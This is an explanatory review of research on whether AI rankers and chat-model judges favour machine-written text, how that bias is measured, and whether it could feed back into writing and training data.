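# Feedback loops between AI selection, human writing and training data

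## What the loop is and what would have to be true for it to run

AI systems now rank search results, shortlist job applicants, review papers and pick the sources that chatbots cite. Several studies have found that such systems favour text written by AI. If writers adapt to that preference and the favoured text later becomes training data for new AI systems, the preference could reinforce itself. Researchers have measured some parts of this cycle and simulated others, and commentators often assume the rest.

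Kumari's *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?* gives the example of a gadget review spreading across the web. Someone tests a new gadget by hand and publishes a review. An AI system summarises it, another site turns the summary into a buying guide, and a third site rewrites the guide. A different AI system then retrieves these pages to answer a shopper's question. Several pages seem to agree, although only one person tested the gadget.

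Now suppose the search system ranks the rewritten guide above the original review, though both contain the same information. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) observed this pattern in the laboratory in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. When language models rewrote scientific abstracts and Wikipedia passages without changing the meaning, search models tended to rank the rewritten copies higher. Other reviewers notice which pages do well and start rewriting their own drafts with a chatbot. A crawler, software that copies web pages in bulk, collects the results. A developer trains its next language model on them, and a search company trains its next ranking model on them too. Both new models were trained on more rewritten prose than the models they replace. This example combines steps that different studies examine separately.

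### How the systems involved work

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers train it on huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet, by adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that come next. To write, the model draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question can get different answers. The spread of answers should roughly mirror the spread of views in the training text (Druck and Smith, 2026, *RAG Collapse*), although later training on human preferences can shift it. Many chatbots also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first fetches documents, usually from the web, and the model writes its answer from them. "Machine-written text" means text that a language model generated or substantially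 rewrote.

A ranker takes a query and a set of documents, scores each document for relevance and sorts them. Large search systems often do this in two stages. A fast retriever pulls candidates from the whole index, and a slower re-ranker then orders them. Older rankers mostly count the words that the query and document share. Neural rankers are built on language models and usually learn from queries paired with passages that people have marked as relevant or irrelevant. A neural ranker can therefore learn unintended patterns from its own training data.

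An AI selector is an AI system whose output determines which texts people see, cite, shortlist, publish or keep. Examples include rankers, models that screen résumés, and quality classifiers, which are small models that score web pages so that developers can drop the low scorers from a training corpus. AI selection can therefore act on the same page twice, first when a search engine shows it and again when a corpus builder keeps it.

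Researchers use several names for this preference. Dai and colleagues introduced "source bias" for a search system's tendency to rank machine-written text above human text of equivalent meaning, and the term now covers recommendation systems too. Self-preference is a model's narrower tendency to rate its own output above equally good text from people or other models. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studies it where both applicants and employers use language models. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) lists further names for the preference when models act as judges, including "familiarity bias". The distinction matters to writers because almost any chatbot will help under source bias, whereas under self-preference a writer benefits from guessing which model the selector uses.

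Three quantities make the preference measurable. The pool share, p, is the fraction of machine-written texts among all candidates. The exposure share, e, is their fraction among the texts that the selector shows or picks. The selection multiplier compares the odds:

selection multiplier = [e ÷ (1 − e)] ÷ [p ÷ (1 − p)]

The multiplier measures how much more easily one kind of text gets through, whatever the reason, and a value of 1 means no net favour. According to an essay in Search Engine Journal, machine-written pages made up two-thirds of the pool and more than 80% of what the system retrieved in an experiment by Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. The odds of a page being machine-written rose from 2 in the pool to at least 4 in the results, so the multiplier was at least 2. But the added pages imitated content optimised for search engines, which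 could produce the same multiplier without any source bias.

### The four links and their conditions

**Selection.** For the loop to run in a given setting, the AI selectors deployed there must have a multiplier above 1, and it must come from something writers can acquire by using a language model. A preference in a paired laboratory test is not enough to establish such a multiplier, because a working search engine also weighs things like reputation and spam signals.

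Some evidence suggests that search and answer engines favor human writing. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* found that only 14% of articles ranking in Google Search and 18% of those cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity were machine-written. Southern (2026), in *Heavily AI-Flagged Pages Still Rank Across Google's Top 10*, reports data in which pages with higher AI-detector scores tended to rank lower in Google. However, Druck and Smith classed 38.9% of the references in their ChatGPT sample as AI-generated (including mixed text) in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

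The meaning of these figures depends on the pool. The machine-written share of new online articles has held near 50% for more than a year (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026). Against that pool, Graphite's 14% gives a multiplier of about 0.16. But the Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of sampled web pages, and on 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release (Southern, *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*, 2026). With 35% as the pool, the multiplier is 0.3. With 10%, it is about 1.5, an advantage rather than a penalty. None of the three is a serious estimate, because the samples differ in date, detector and type of page. Researchers also told Axios that no current tool allows a definitive count (*AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025).

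**Response by writers.** The loop requires people to change how they write, or how much they use a model, because of what the selector rewards. A rise in chatbot use is weak evidence of this, since chatbots also save time. This condition fails if writers who face an AI selector change no more than similar writers who face human readers, or if writers don't adjust when a selector changes its criteria.

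In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated writers adapting to an AI ranker. One model ranked documents for 20 rounds. After each round, a second model rewrote about 29% of the lower-ranked documents to resemble the winners, and a third judged quality. The correlation between resemblance to the winners and quality fell by 0.047 in retail, 0.065 in debate and 0.104 in news. In a control condition, where the rewriting aimed at randomly chosen features, the correlation changed by +0.001, +0.014 and −0.036. Most of the decline therefore came from rewriting documents to resemble the winners, not from rewriting in general. The simulated writers adapted because the program made them, so the experiment doesn't show whether people adapt this way.

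**Entry into training data.** The text that selection encouraged must end up in the corpora that developers train on. A corpus builder may prefer pages that already do well, in which case exposure directly affects what is included. If the builder instead crawls pages regardless of rank, search selection affects the corpus only by changing what people write. Filtering follows in either case. Kumari notes that leading developers differ in their datasets and filtering, so a count of machine-written pages on the open web does not show what a model learns from. The link fails if the filtered corpora contain no more of the favoured text than they would have without the selector.

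**Retraining.** This link has one branch for generators and another for selectors. On the generator branch, a language model trained on the new corpus must produce more of the favoured kind of text than it otherwise would. Curation, which means choosing among generated texts before training on them, can strengthen or weaken the traits the selector favoured. Reference data, which comes from outside the loop and is usually human-written, can keep the model from shifting when developers mix it into each round. The generator branch fails if a model trained with the selected text writes no differently from an otherwise identical model trained without it.

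For the selector branch of the loop to run, each new ranker must favour machine-written text at least as strongly as the last. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) describes how training could produce this preference. Passages that people marked as relevant differ from the rest in surface properties such as fluency, and machine-written passages differ from human ones in similar ways, so a ranker that learns to use those properties as a shortcut for relevance can also learn to favour machine-written text. The effect depends on the training data. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), further training on machine-written collections reinforced the bias, while one human-written collection shifted rankers towards human text and another had no consistent effect. If successive rankers, tested on the same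 pairs of texts, show a constant or shrinking preference, retraining is not amplifying the bias.

Even with all four links in place, the share of machine-written text can settle at a modest level. If every text the selector shows goes into the next pool and nothing else does, the odds of machine-written text grow by the selection multiplier each round. With a multiplier of 1.5, a pool share of 10% becomes 46% after five rounds and about 86% after ten. If half of each new pool instead comes from outside, and 10% of that half is machine-written, the share climbs to about 16% and stops. These numbers are invented, but the share can level off in the same way with other values.

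Shorter loops are also possible, and recommender systems had them before language models existed. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes simulations in which popular items became more popular because the system kept showing them and then learned from the resulting clicks. *Source Echo Chamber* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to machine-written items and found that source bias grew as those items entered users' histories and the recommender's training data. Retrieval-augmented generation permits a loop with no retraining at all. Druck and Smith turned a model's answers into articles and fed the articles back to it as sources. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model came to give essentially the same answer every time, which did not happen in a control without pages the model had written. These studies test only the links they include, and the retrieval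 experiments don't test whether machine-written text enters training corpora.

### Two processes that look similar

Models can degrade by training on their own output, even without a selector. This is usually called model collapse, the loss of rare content and quality in models trained repeatedly on model output. Druck and Smith illustrate it with a fair die. In ten rolls, there is roughly a one-in-six chance that no 2 comes up. If the die is then reweighted to match those ten rolls, the 2 can never come up again. The 2 is lost only because a small sample happened to miss it, and a second attempt might lose the 5 instead.

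Unlike chance, a selector with a stable preference shifts the results in the same direction each time. Both effects appear in Druck and Smith's experiments. They asked nine times who the best Twitch streamers are, and different names survived in different runs, as chance would predict. The models also cited self-authored pages more often than the number of such pages would suggest, which is selection. So if a model deteriorates when trained on its own output, that alone isn't evidence about selectors. Comparing the same training run with and without a selector would show the selector's effect.

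Low production costs can also make machine-written text spread in a way that looks like the loop. Graphite describes companies publishing generated articles as a low-cost way to grow their traffic, which can make sense even where search engines work against such articles. If a generated article costs a twentieth as much as a human one and is a sixth as likely to rank, each ranked article costs less than a third as much. Machine-written text could therefore fill much of the pool even with a selection multiplier well below 1.

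A rising share of AI text in the pool is therefore poor evidence for the loop. The plateau that Axios reports is not strong evidence against it either, because the share would level off in a diluted loop, and use of a cheap technology also levels off once most people who want it have it. Faster growth where AI selectors decide, at similar writing costs, would be better evidence for the loop. Popular accounts often skip this comparison. The Search Engine Journal essay combines source bias, retrieval collapse and model collapse into a single mechanism. Each component has research behind it, but the connections between them are mostly inference.

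### Two feared outcomes

One fear is that AI selection will impose what Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, call a "gate tax". If AI assistants favour pitches written with a good language model, anyone who wants a fair hearing has to pay for access to one. People who write without AI because they cannot or will not pay lose out, and those who do pay bear a cost that serves no purpose. One biased selector can cause this harm in a single round of decisions, without a loop, though a loop could make it larger and harder to undo.

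The other fear is loss of variety. Homogenization is a fall in the variety of style or content across many texts, and model collapse would be its counterpart inside the models. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) separates the two fears by testing three hypotheses: that machine-written text dominates search results, that human text drops out of sight, and that the views shown become uniform.

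Variety can shrink while human writers keep their advantage in search. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports on a study of archived websites in which AI-generated texts were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human ones. The study measured correlations and involved no selector. If many people use the same few models because they are cheap, the web may become more uniform however search engines rank pages. The study did not find that individual writing styles were disappearing, so claims about variety should specify whether they concern meaning or style.

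The reverse can also happen, with the ranking increasingly favouring a recognisable profile while the texts stay about as varied as before. In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, top-ranked documents became easier to tell apart from the rest by their measured features in all six subject areas. Yet the average similarity between documents answering the same query changed by at most 0.014, on a scale where 1 means identical, and in retail it fell slightly. A writer who ignored the profile could therefore rank lower.

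## Testing whether an AI selector prefers machine-written text

Selection is the easiest of the four links to test in a laboratory, because a researcher can keep the item or the content fixed and vary only who wrote the text. The two standard designs are the paired-choice test, in which a chat model picks between two descriptions of the same item, and the ranking test, in which a search model sorts a collection that includes a machine-written version of every human text. Paired choice suits chatbots that recommend or shortlist things, and ranking suits search engines.

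### The paired-choice test

Laurito and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test. They modelled it on studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers sent Swedish employers identical applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. In the AI version, the texts carry no names or labels, so the prose is the only clue to authorship. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Collect items that people have already described. Laurito and colleagues used advertisements for 109 products, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films.
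2. Have a language model describe the same items without seeing the human descriptions. For products, GPT-4 first reduced each human advertisement to a bare list of features, and the writing model worked from that list and the product's title. For papers, the model read the full text without the abstract. For films, it received only the title and year.
3. Match the lengths. Without a word limit, the models' abstracts ran two to three times as long as the human ones.
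4. Ask the selector to choose an item: which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review, which film to buy.
5. Show every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time.
6. Record each choice, and count the answers that contain no clear choice as invalid.
7. Show the same pairs to people who don't know which text a model wrote, and use their choices as a baseline.

The fourth step makes the result easier to interpret because both advertisements in a pair describe the same product, so a steady preference for one cannot reflect a better product. The film test is less controlled because its writing models relied on what they had learned about each film in training. The two summaries may therefore cover different parts of the plot, and a selector could reasonably prefer one for the events it describes.

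Invalid answers can change the result too. Laurito and colleagues dropped them before computing any shares, tolerated invalid-answer rates of up to about 30%, and treated rates above half as a sign that the prompt needed changing. In their checks, GPT-3.5 gave no usable answer in 44 of 220 product comparisons, and the open-weight model Mixtral gave none in 73 of 500 film comparisons. If a model answers 80 of 100 comparisons and picks the machine text in 60, its preference is 75% of the valid answers but only 60% of all comparisons. If the model tends to avoid a clear answer when the two texts seem equally good, dropping those cases overstates its preference.

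The test also requires that a person wrote the human text in each pair. The abstracts and film summaries came from collections published in 2019 and 2013, before chatbots were in common use. The product advertisements came from a shopping site, and if some sellers had already used a chatbot to write them, the test would understate the preference. Researchers can't reliably tell afterwards which texts a chatbot wrote. According to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, online readers flagged three of the five winning entries in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize as AI-generated. A detection tool gave the same result, but the publisher's check was inconclusive.

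### What the models chose

In the 2024 version of their study, Laurito and colleagues tested product descriptions and paper abstracts. GPT-4 chose its own product descriptions over the human ones 88% of the time, while human judges chose GPT-4's descriptions 28% of the time. For abstracts, the figures were 77% and 60%. Laurito and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was biased in the product test, where the human judges preferred the human descriptions. They called the abstract test inconclusive because the human judges also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so GPT-4 might simply write better abstracts than scientists do.

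The final version, published in the journal PNAS in 2025, added the film summaries and more models that both wrote and selected text. It compares the models' choices with people's choices for text written by two of the models.

| Item | Writer of the machine text | Models chose machine text | People chose machine text | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 |
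| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

These shares convert into selection multipliers. Half the texts in a paired test are machine-written, so the odds in the pool are 1 and the multiplier equals the odds that the machine-written text wins. The multiplier is about 8 (89 ÷ 11) for GPT-4's product descriptions, 2.3 for its film summaries and 1.3 for GPT-3.5's film summaries. These multipliers apply only to the paired test, since a deployed selector also uses signals other than the prose.

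The per-model results from 2024 help separate source bias from self-preference. GPT-3.5 chose its own product descriptions over human ones 74% of the time, but chose GPT-4's over human ones 89% of the time. Mixtral-8x22B, which wrote none of the texts in the GPT-4 version, chose GPT-4's descriptions in 95% of comparisons. Self-preference can't explain either result. These selectors favoured something in GPT-4's prose that GPT-3.5's had less of. The smallest model in the results, Qwen1.5-4B, stayed between 50% and 56% throughout, which could mean that it had no preference or couldn't do the task.

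Sales talk could also explain the preference for machine-written text. The first prompt for product descriptions told the writing model to make the product attractive to buyers, and the descriptions tended to exaggerate. Laurito and colleagues therefore wrote a second prompt that asked only for a product listing. GPT-4's preference for its own text fell only from 88% to 87%. Its preference for GPT-3.5's text fell from 62% to 55%, so exaggeration may have made the weaker model's text more appealing.

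The human data in the comparison are much more limited. Thirteen research assistants took part, six for each set of items. They made hundreds of choices, but choices from six people are weaker evidence about readers in general than the same number from hundreds of people. One assistant with unusual taste could shift a figure by several points.

People and models also had slightly different tasks. People could say they had no preference, but the prompts for products and papers told the models to choose exactly one item. The 2024 figures include people's "no preference" answers in the total but exclude the models' invalid answers. In 279 human judgments on GPT-4's abstracts, people preferred the machine text 167 times, the human text 88 times and neither 24 times. Excluding the "no preference" answers raises the share of people's judgments that favoured machine text from 60% to 65% and narrows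 the gap with GPT-4 from 17 percentage points to 12. For product descriptions, the same correction raises the human share only from 28% to 30%, so the gap there remains.

### How order bias hides a preference

Many chat models tend to pick whichever option comes first. In the final version of the study, Llama-3.1-70B chose the first product description in 73% of comparisons, and GPT-4 chose the first film summary at the same rate. Other models leaned towards the second option. In the 2024 version, the small Llama-3-8b picked the first abstract only 17% of the time. This bias varies with the task as well as the model, so a result for product descriptions can't be assumed to apply to film summaries.

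Showing each pair in both orders keeps this habit from favouring either kind of author. It does not remove the habit's effect on the size of the result. Laurito and colleagues give an example. Suppose that in 80% of comparisons a judge picks the first text whatever it contains. In the other 20% it responds to the content, and there it chooses the machine text nine times out of ten. Because every pair appears in both orders, the position-driven choices split evenly between human and machine text. The observed share of machine text is then

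0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 40% + 18% = 58%.

Order bias pulls the observed preference towards 50%, so it can hide a strong preference. If position decides 80% of a judge's choices and the judge picks the machine-written text in 90% of the rest, the observed share is only 58%. In general, if position decides a share f of the choices and t is the preference in the rest, the observed share is f × 50% + (1 − f) × t.

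The formula can also be used in reverse to correct an observed result. If the content-driven choices are split equally between first and second place, f is twice the first-place rate minus 1. GPT-4's first-place rate of 73% on films gives an f of about 47%. If a judge had that f and an observed preference of 70% (the models' combined figure for GPT-4's film summaries), its preference in the content-driven choices would be about 88%.

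That correction can overstate the preference. A judge may pick the first option mainly when it rates the two texts as equally good. In that case, the modest preference measured across all pairs is accurate, and the 88% applies only to the pairs where the judge found a difference. Laurito and colleagues did not correct their figures. Readers would learn more from three rates than from a single average: how often the machine text won in both orders, how often the human text did, and how often the winner changed with the order.

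### The ranking test

Search models score thousands of documents instead of choosing between two. Dai and colleagues therefore built collections in which every human text had a machine-written copy. They used two standard search datasets from before the chatbot era, SciFact (5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 test queries) and NQ320K (109,739 Wikipedia passages and 7,830 queries). The language model Llama 2 rewrote every text in response to the instruction "Please rewrite the following text", and ChatGPT did the same for SciFact. The prompts did not include the queries, so the models could not tailor the copies to them. If people had marked an abstract as relevant to a query, its copy was also labelled relevant.

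Each search model then ranked the mixed collection, and Dai and colleagues scored the ranking twice. The first scoring counted only relevant human texts as correct and treated the machine copies as wrong answers. The second did the reverse. The score, NDCG, runs from 0 to 100 and rises as relevant documents move up the list. When it covers only the first place, it is simply the percentage of queries whose top result is relevant. Relative Δ compares the two scores:

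Relative Δ = (human score − machine score) ÷ [½ × (human score + machine score)] × 100%

A negative Relative Δ means that the search model ranked machine-written copies higher. For ANCE, an early neural retriever, the scores for first place on SciFact were 15.3 for human text and 24.7 for Llama 2's copies. Dividing the difference, −9.4, by half the sum, 20, gives a Relative Δ of −47%. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl print the formula without the half, which would give −23.5% for the same scores. But their table lists −47.0, so they computed their figures with the half, and the numbers in the two papers are comparable.

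Across 300 queries, ANCE ranked a relevant human abstract first for 46, a relevant machine copy first for 74, and an irrelevant result first for the other 180. Machine copies therefore made up about 62% of the relevant top results, a selection multiplier of 1.6, which is less dramatic than the Relative Δ of −47% sounds. For any Relative Δ at first place, the machine share is 50% minus a quarter of Relative Δ, so the scale runs from −200% to +200%.

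The measure divides by the scores themselves, so it can also make a small difference look large when a search model rarely finds anything relevant. Xion and Nejdl report a retriever with scores of 3.0 and 6.7 on SciFact, or 9 queries against 20, which gives a Relative Δ of −75.9%. A reader who sees only the percentage would think this retriever's bias is much better established than ANCE's.

Dai and colleagues tested four neural retrievers on both datasets, and all four ranked Llama 2's copies first more often than the originals. Relative Δ ranged from −7.1% to −51.8%, or multipliers from about 1.1 to 1.7. ChatGPT's copies of the SciFact abstracts gave similar results, from −22.1% to −32.8%. The preference was much weaker further down the list. For ANCE, relative Δ shrank from −47% at first place to −14.2% over the top five, because a list of five often has room for both versions. A searcher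 who reads five results would usually lose little, but a chatbot that uses only the top document could miss the human original.

The keyword rankers TF-IDF and BM25, by contrast, placed human abstracts ahead of Llama 2's copies on SciFact, with Relative Δ at +25.6% and +23.9% respectively. Dai and colleagues suggest that this is because people write the queries, which therefore share more vocabulary with human texts. But BM25 showed no preference for the top result when ChatGPT had written the copies. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) likewise describes the preferences of keyword methods as varying, for reasons earlier work had not explained.

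On SciFact, Dai and colleagues also had two neural models re-rank BM25's top 100 results. With Llama 2's copies and a multiplier of 2, the score went from +23.9% under BM25, which favours human text, to −67.3% after re-ranking by monoT5, the strongest lean toward machine-written text among the search models they tested. Using keyword search for the first stage therefore does little to protect human writers if a neural model decides the final order.

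Not all neural rankers favour machine-written text. Xion and Nejdl found that Contriever, one of the four retrievers in the original study, favoured human text on both datasets before its supervised training.

### Could the machine text simply be better?

An AI selector may choose machine-written text because that text is better. Such a preference still feeds the loop, since it lets more machine-written text through. But text quality matters for fairness, because a writer who loses to a better text has less to complain about. It also matters for how much AI selectors add to the loop, because handing them the decision changes little if human editors and shoppers would have made the same choices.

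Laurito and colleagues answer the objection with their human baseline. They argue that whatever makes one description more informative than another should also persuade people, so the human rate is a plausible upper limit on what real quality can explain. They count only the models' excess over that rate as bias. On this reasoning, quality is hard to accept as the explanation for the product result, because the people preferred the human advertisements. The results for papers and films depend on gaps of 17 and 12 points, which might have been smaller or larger with different research assistants.

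The 2024 version concedes that models might be "superhuman" shoppers that notice useful signals people miss, which would weaken the argument. People can also be swayed by polish that has nothing to do with quality, a possibility Laurito and colleagues call "AI charisma". If the human assistants were swayed in this way, real quality explains even less of the models' choices than the human rate suggests. A human baseline can only show whether models and people choose alike, not which of these is happening.

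The human and machine texts in the ranking test were less likely to differ in quality, because the machine copies were plain rewrites. To check this, Dai and colleagues tested search models on a collection of only human texts and one of only machine copies, and the models found relevant documents about as well in both. They also had human annotators compare 50 pairs from each dataset without knowing the source. By majority vote, the two versions were equally relevant in 100% of the SciFact pairs and 98% of the NQ320K pairs, and equally well written in 86% and 90%, respectively.

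The quality check is weaker because the annotators were the researchers and their colleagues, and because they often disagreed. On SciFact, the majority judged the writing equal in 43 pairs, but all three annotators agreed on only 20 of those. Still, the pairs with a clear winner split almost evenly between human and machine text, so the check gives no sign of a quality advantage big enough to produce the rankings.

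### Which readers should set the baseline?

Blind studies from 2026 show that which text readers judge better depends heavily on who the readers are. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes, and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) imitate well-known authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. Writers and models worked from the same instructions, which included twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. The 28 writers and 131 college-educated members of the public then judged pairs of excerpts without knowing that one in each pair came from a model. The writers never judged their own excerpts.

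The experts judged the human excerpt better written in 82.7% of the 150 pairs, and the lay judges in 44.0%. A split at least as uneven as the lay judges' would arise by chance about one time in six, so their result is closer to indifference than to a preference for machine prose. The lay judges also agreed with one another little more than chance would predict, while agreement among the experts was moderate to substantial. In their written reasons, lay judges praised text that flowed well or was easy to follow, and one complained about the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. Experts wrote more about narrative voice, imagery and what the characters' actions revealed.

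Suppose an AI selector picks the machine text in 70% of such pairs. Its excess is 14 points over the lay judges, who picked it in 56%, but nearly 53 points over the experts, who picked it in 17.3%. The baseline should therefore come from the people whose decisions the selector replaces, such as ordinary shoppers for a shopping assistant or experienced editors for a system that screens manuscripts.

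Expert preferences also change with the model being judged. Chakrabarty and Dhillon trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time, and repeated the comparison with 90 pairs. This time the experts chose the machine excerpt in 62.2% of pairs and the lay judges in 68.9%. Further training may have removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that had marked the earlier excerpts as machine-written. In interviews afterwards, one writer worried about having rewarded readability over originality. A human baseline measured on one model's prose can therefore be badly wrong for the next model's.

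A larger study from Villanova University, *Bot or not* by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, found a similar result among general readers. It compared three published short stories by human authors with three counterparts by ChatGPT. More than 1,600 people each read and rated one story. On average, they rated the ChatGPT stories as higher in quality and more absorbing.

The researchers in the Villanova study told every reader either that a human had written the story or that an AI had, and this label was sometimes false, according to TVN24's *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi. Wyniki nowego badania*. The ratings were therefore not blind, though news coverage can suggest they were. Readers gave higher ratings to stories labeled as human-written, whoever had written them. Because half the readers saw each label, this effect should largely cancel out in a comparison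 of human and AI stories. However, the ratings cover only six stories, and a different six might produce different results.

In two further Villanova experiments, which did hide the author, 424 and 481 people read one human-written and one machine-written story and guessed which was which. They identified the machine-written story in 39.93% and 51.97% of cases respectively, where chance would give 50%. Weisberg explains the higher ratings by saying that the machine-written stories were clearer and more direct, and tended to state their message outright, while the human authors left readers to infer it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's lay judges said they liked similar qualities.

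Authorship labels may sway AI judges as well as people, as the title of *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) suggests. A test of how a selector responds to prose should therefore hide authorship from both the selector and the human judges, as Laurito and colleagues and Dai and colleagues did. A deployed system may see a byline or an AI-use disclosure next to the text, so its choices could differ from those in the laboratory.

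Other reader studies are smaller or point the other way. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, gave 20 readers two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the Italian novelist Alberto Moravia, without telling them who wrote which. They modestly preferred the machine-written ones, but with so few readers and a single human story, the result is weak evidence about Italian fiction in general. Appel, Malecki and colleagues used 200 stories, half by ChatGPT and half by students. Their 380 readers found the two kinds equally entertaining and novel, but felt less drawn into the world of the machine-written stories. The researchers attribute this difference to ChatGPT using fewer personal pronouns.

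Book buyers, who spend their own money, may behave differently from paid judges. Dan Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, describes a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles in which those with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. This shows that a preference in a reading test need not carry over to a market, but not that buyers disliked the prose, since they also respond to covers, reviews and an author's existing readership.

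Given these studies, the product result from Laurito and colleagues is the best evidence that models favour machine prose for reasons people don't share. For abstracts and film summaries, people also tend to prefer the machine-written versions, so part of the models' preference may reflect qualities that ordinary readers like too.

### Do newer models have the same preference?

The most widely quoted figures describe old systems. Laurito and colleagues found the 89% preference in a November 2023 version of GPT-4, not in any assistant that people use today. The newest open-weight models they tested date from 2024, and the retrievers in Dai and colleagues' study are older still.

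*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, from April 2026, extends the tests to 13 neural retrievers and 14 datasets, up from the four retrievers and two datasets that Dai and colleagues used. The 13 include general-purpose embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. The study scores the mix of human and machine-written text among the top five results from −1 to 1, with negative values again meaning a preference for machine-written text. Xu and colleagues tested whether chat models acting as judges favor their own writing when screening résumés, in work they last revised in June 2026.

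In the older data, the models' preference for the machine text rose by 23 points for products, 18 for papers and 14 for films when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as the writer. People's preference rose by only 7, 12 and 1, so the gap between models and people widened in all three tests as the writer improved. Two writers are far too few to establish a trend. The fine-tuning result shows that people's preferences can move sharply once machine prose loses its familiar faults, which would narrow the gap if the models' choices stayed the same.

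A new selector therefore needs its own test, with text from current models and a new human baseline. People and models should get the same options, including "no preference", and enough people should take part that no single person's judgments can change the result.

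## Measuring how much machine-written text search systems and chatbots expose

A preference found in a laboratory test affects readers and writers only if it changes what a search engine shows or what a chatbot cites. Measuring this for a search engine means comparing the pool share with the exposure share. Chatbots add another step because they cite only some of the search results they read. The citation share is the fraction of an answer's cited sources that are machine-written.

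The selection multiplier also equals the share of machine-written texts selected divided by the share of human-written texts selected. Suppose a search system selects 8 of 20 machine-written pages and 2 of 10 human-written pages. Those shares are 40% and 20%, so the multiplier is 2. The odds formula gives the same answer, because the ratio of machine-written to human-written pages rises from 2 in the pool to 4 in the results. If a chatbot then cites machine-written results at 1.5 times the rate of human-written ones, the multiplier for the two steps together is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Relative Δ, the measure from the ranking tests, can't be multiplied across steps in this way.

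### Adding machine-written pages to real search results

Yu and colleagues varied the pool share in a controlled experiment. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries with reference answers, and collected ten of Google's top results for each. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap language model, wrote 20 more pages per question, each by merging a random selection of the ten real pages. They added one synthetic page per question in each of 20 rounds, raising the pool share from 0% to 67%.

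In each round, a ranker chose the top ten pages, and GPT-5-nano answered the question from them and cited its sources. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, checked its answers against reference answers. Yu and colleagues ran the experiment once with GPT-5-nano as the ranker and once with the keyword ranker BM25. The table gives their shares after rounds 5, 10 and 20, and the multipliers calculated from them.

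| Ranker | Pool share | Exposure share | Multiplier, pool to results | Citation share | Multiplier, results to citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 33% | 45% | 1.6 | 53% | 1.4 | 70% |
| GPT-5-nano | 50% | 76% | 3.2 | 79% | 1.2 | 71% |
| GPT-5-nano | 67% | 80% | 2.0 | 82% | 1.1 | 70% |
| BM25 | 33% | 43% | 1.5 | 56% | 1.7 | 69% |
| BM25 | 50% | 68% | 2.1 | 77% | 1.6 | 69% |
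| BM25 | 67% | 81% | 2.1 | 87% | 1.6 | 68% |

The multipliers in round 5 are low partly because of the pool's size. Only five of the fifteen pages were synthetic, so they could fill at most half of the ten places, and the multiplier could not exceed 2. With GPT-5-nano as the ranker, about 4.5 of the five got in.

The later fall from 3.2 to 2.0 has a different cause, since 20 synthetic pages could have filled every place. Doubling the number of synthetic pages from 10 to 20 reduced the places held by real pages only from 2.4 to 2.0. Perhaps many questions have one or two real pages that the ranker puts above almost any synthetic page. The multiplier changed with the pool even though the ranker stayed the same, so a forecast that applies one fixed multiplier in every round can be badly wrong.

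The experiment ran in rounds but had no feedback between them, because every synthetic page came from the same ten real pages, never from earlier synthetic ones, and the researchers set the share of synthetic pages in the pool themselves. The results show how exposure changes with the amount of machine-written text, but not whether that amount would grow.

### Why the synthetic pages won

A preference for machine style is only one possible explanation for these multipliers, because the synthetic pages had other advantages. GPT-5-nano wrote them from pages that Google already ranked highly for the same question, with instructions to act as a specialist in search engine optimisation and to include distinctive keywords from the real pages. The synthetic pages were also correct 67% of the time, compared with 52% for the real ones.

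If a ranker showed only correct pages and chose among them at random, synthetic pages would succeed 67 ÷ 52, or about 1.3, times as often as real ones. Most of the measured multipliers are higher, so correctness alone does not explain them. The merging and the keywords could account for much of the difference, since a page that combines several good results covers more of what a searcher might ask.

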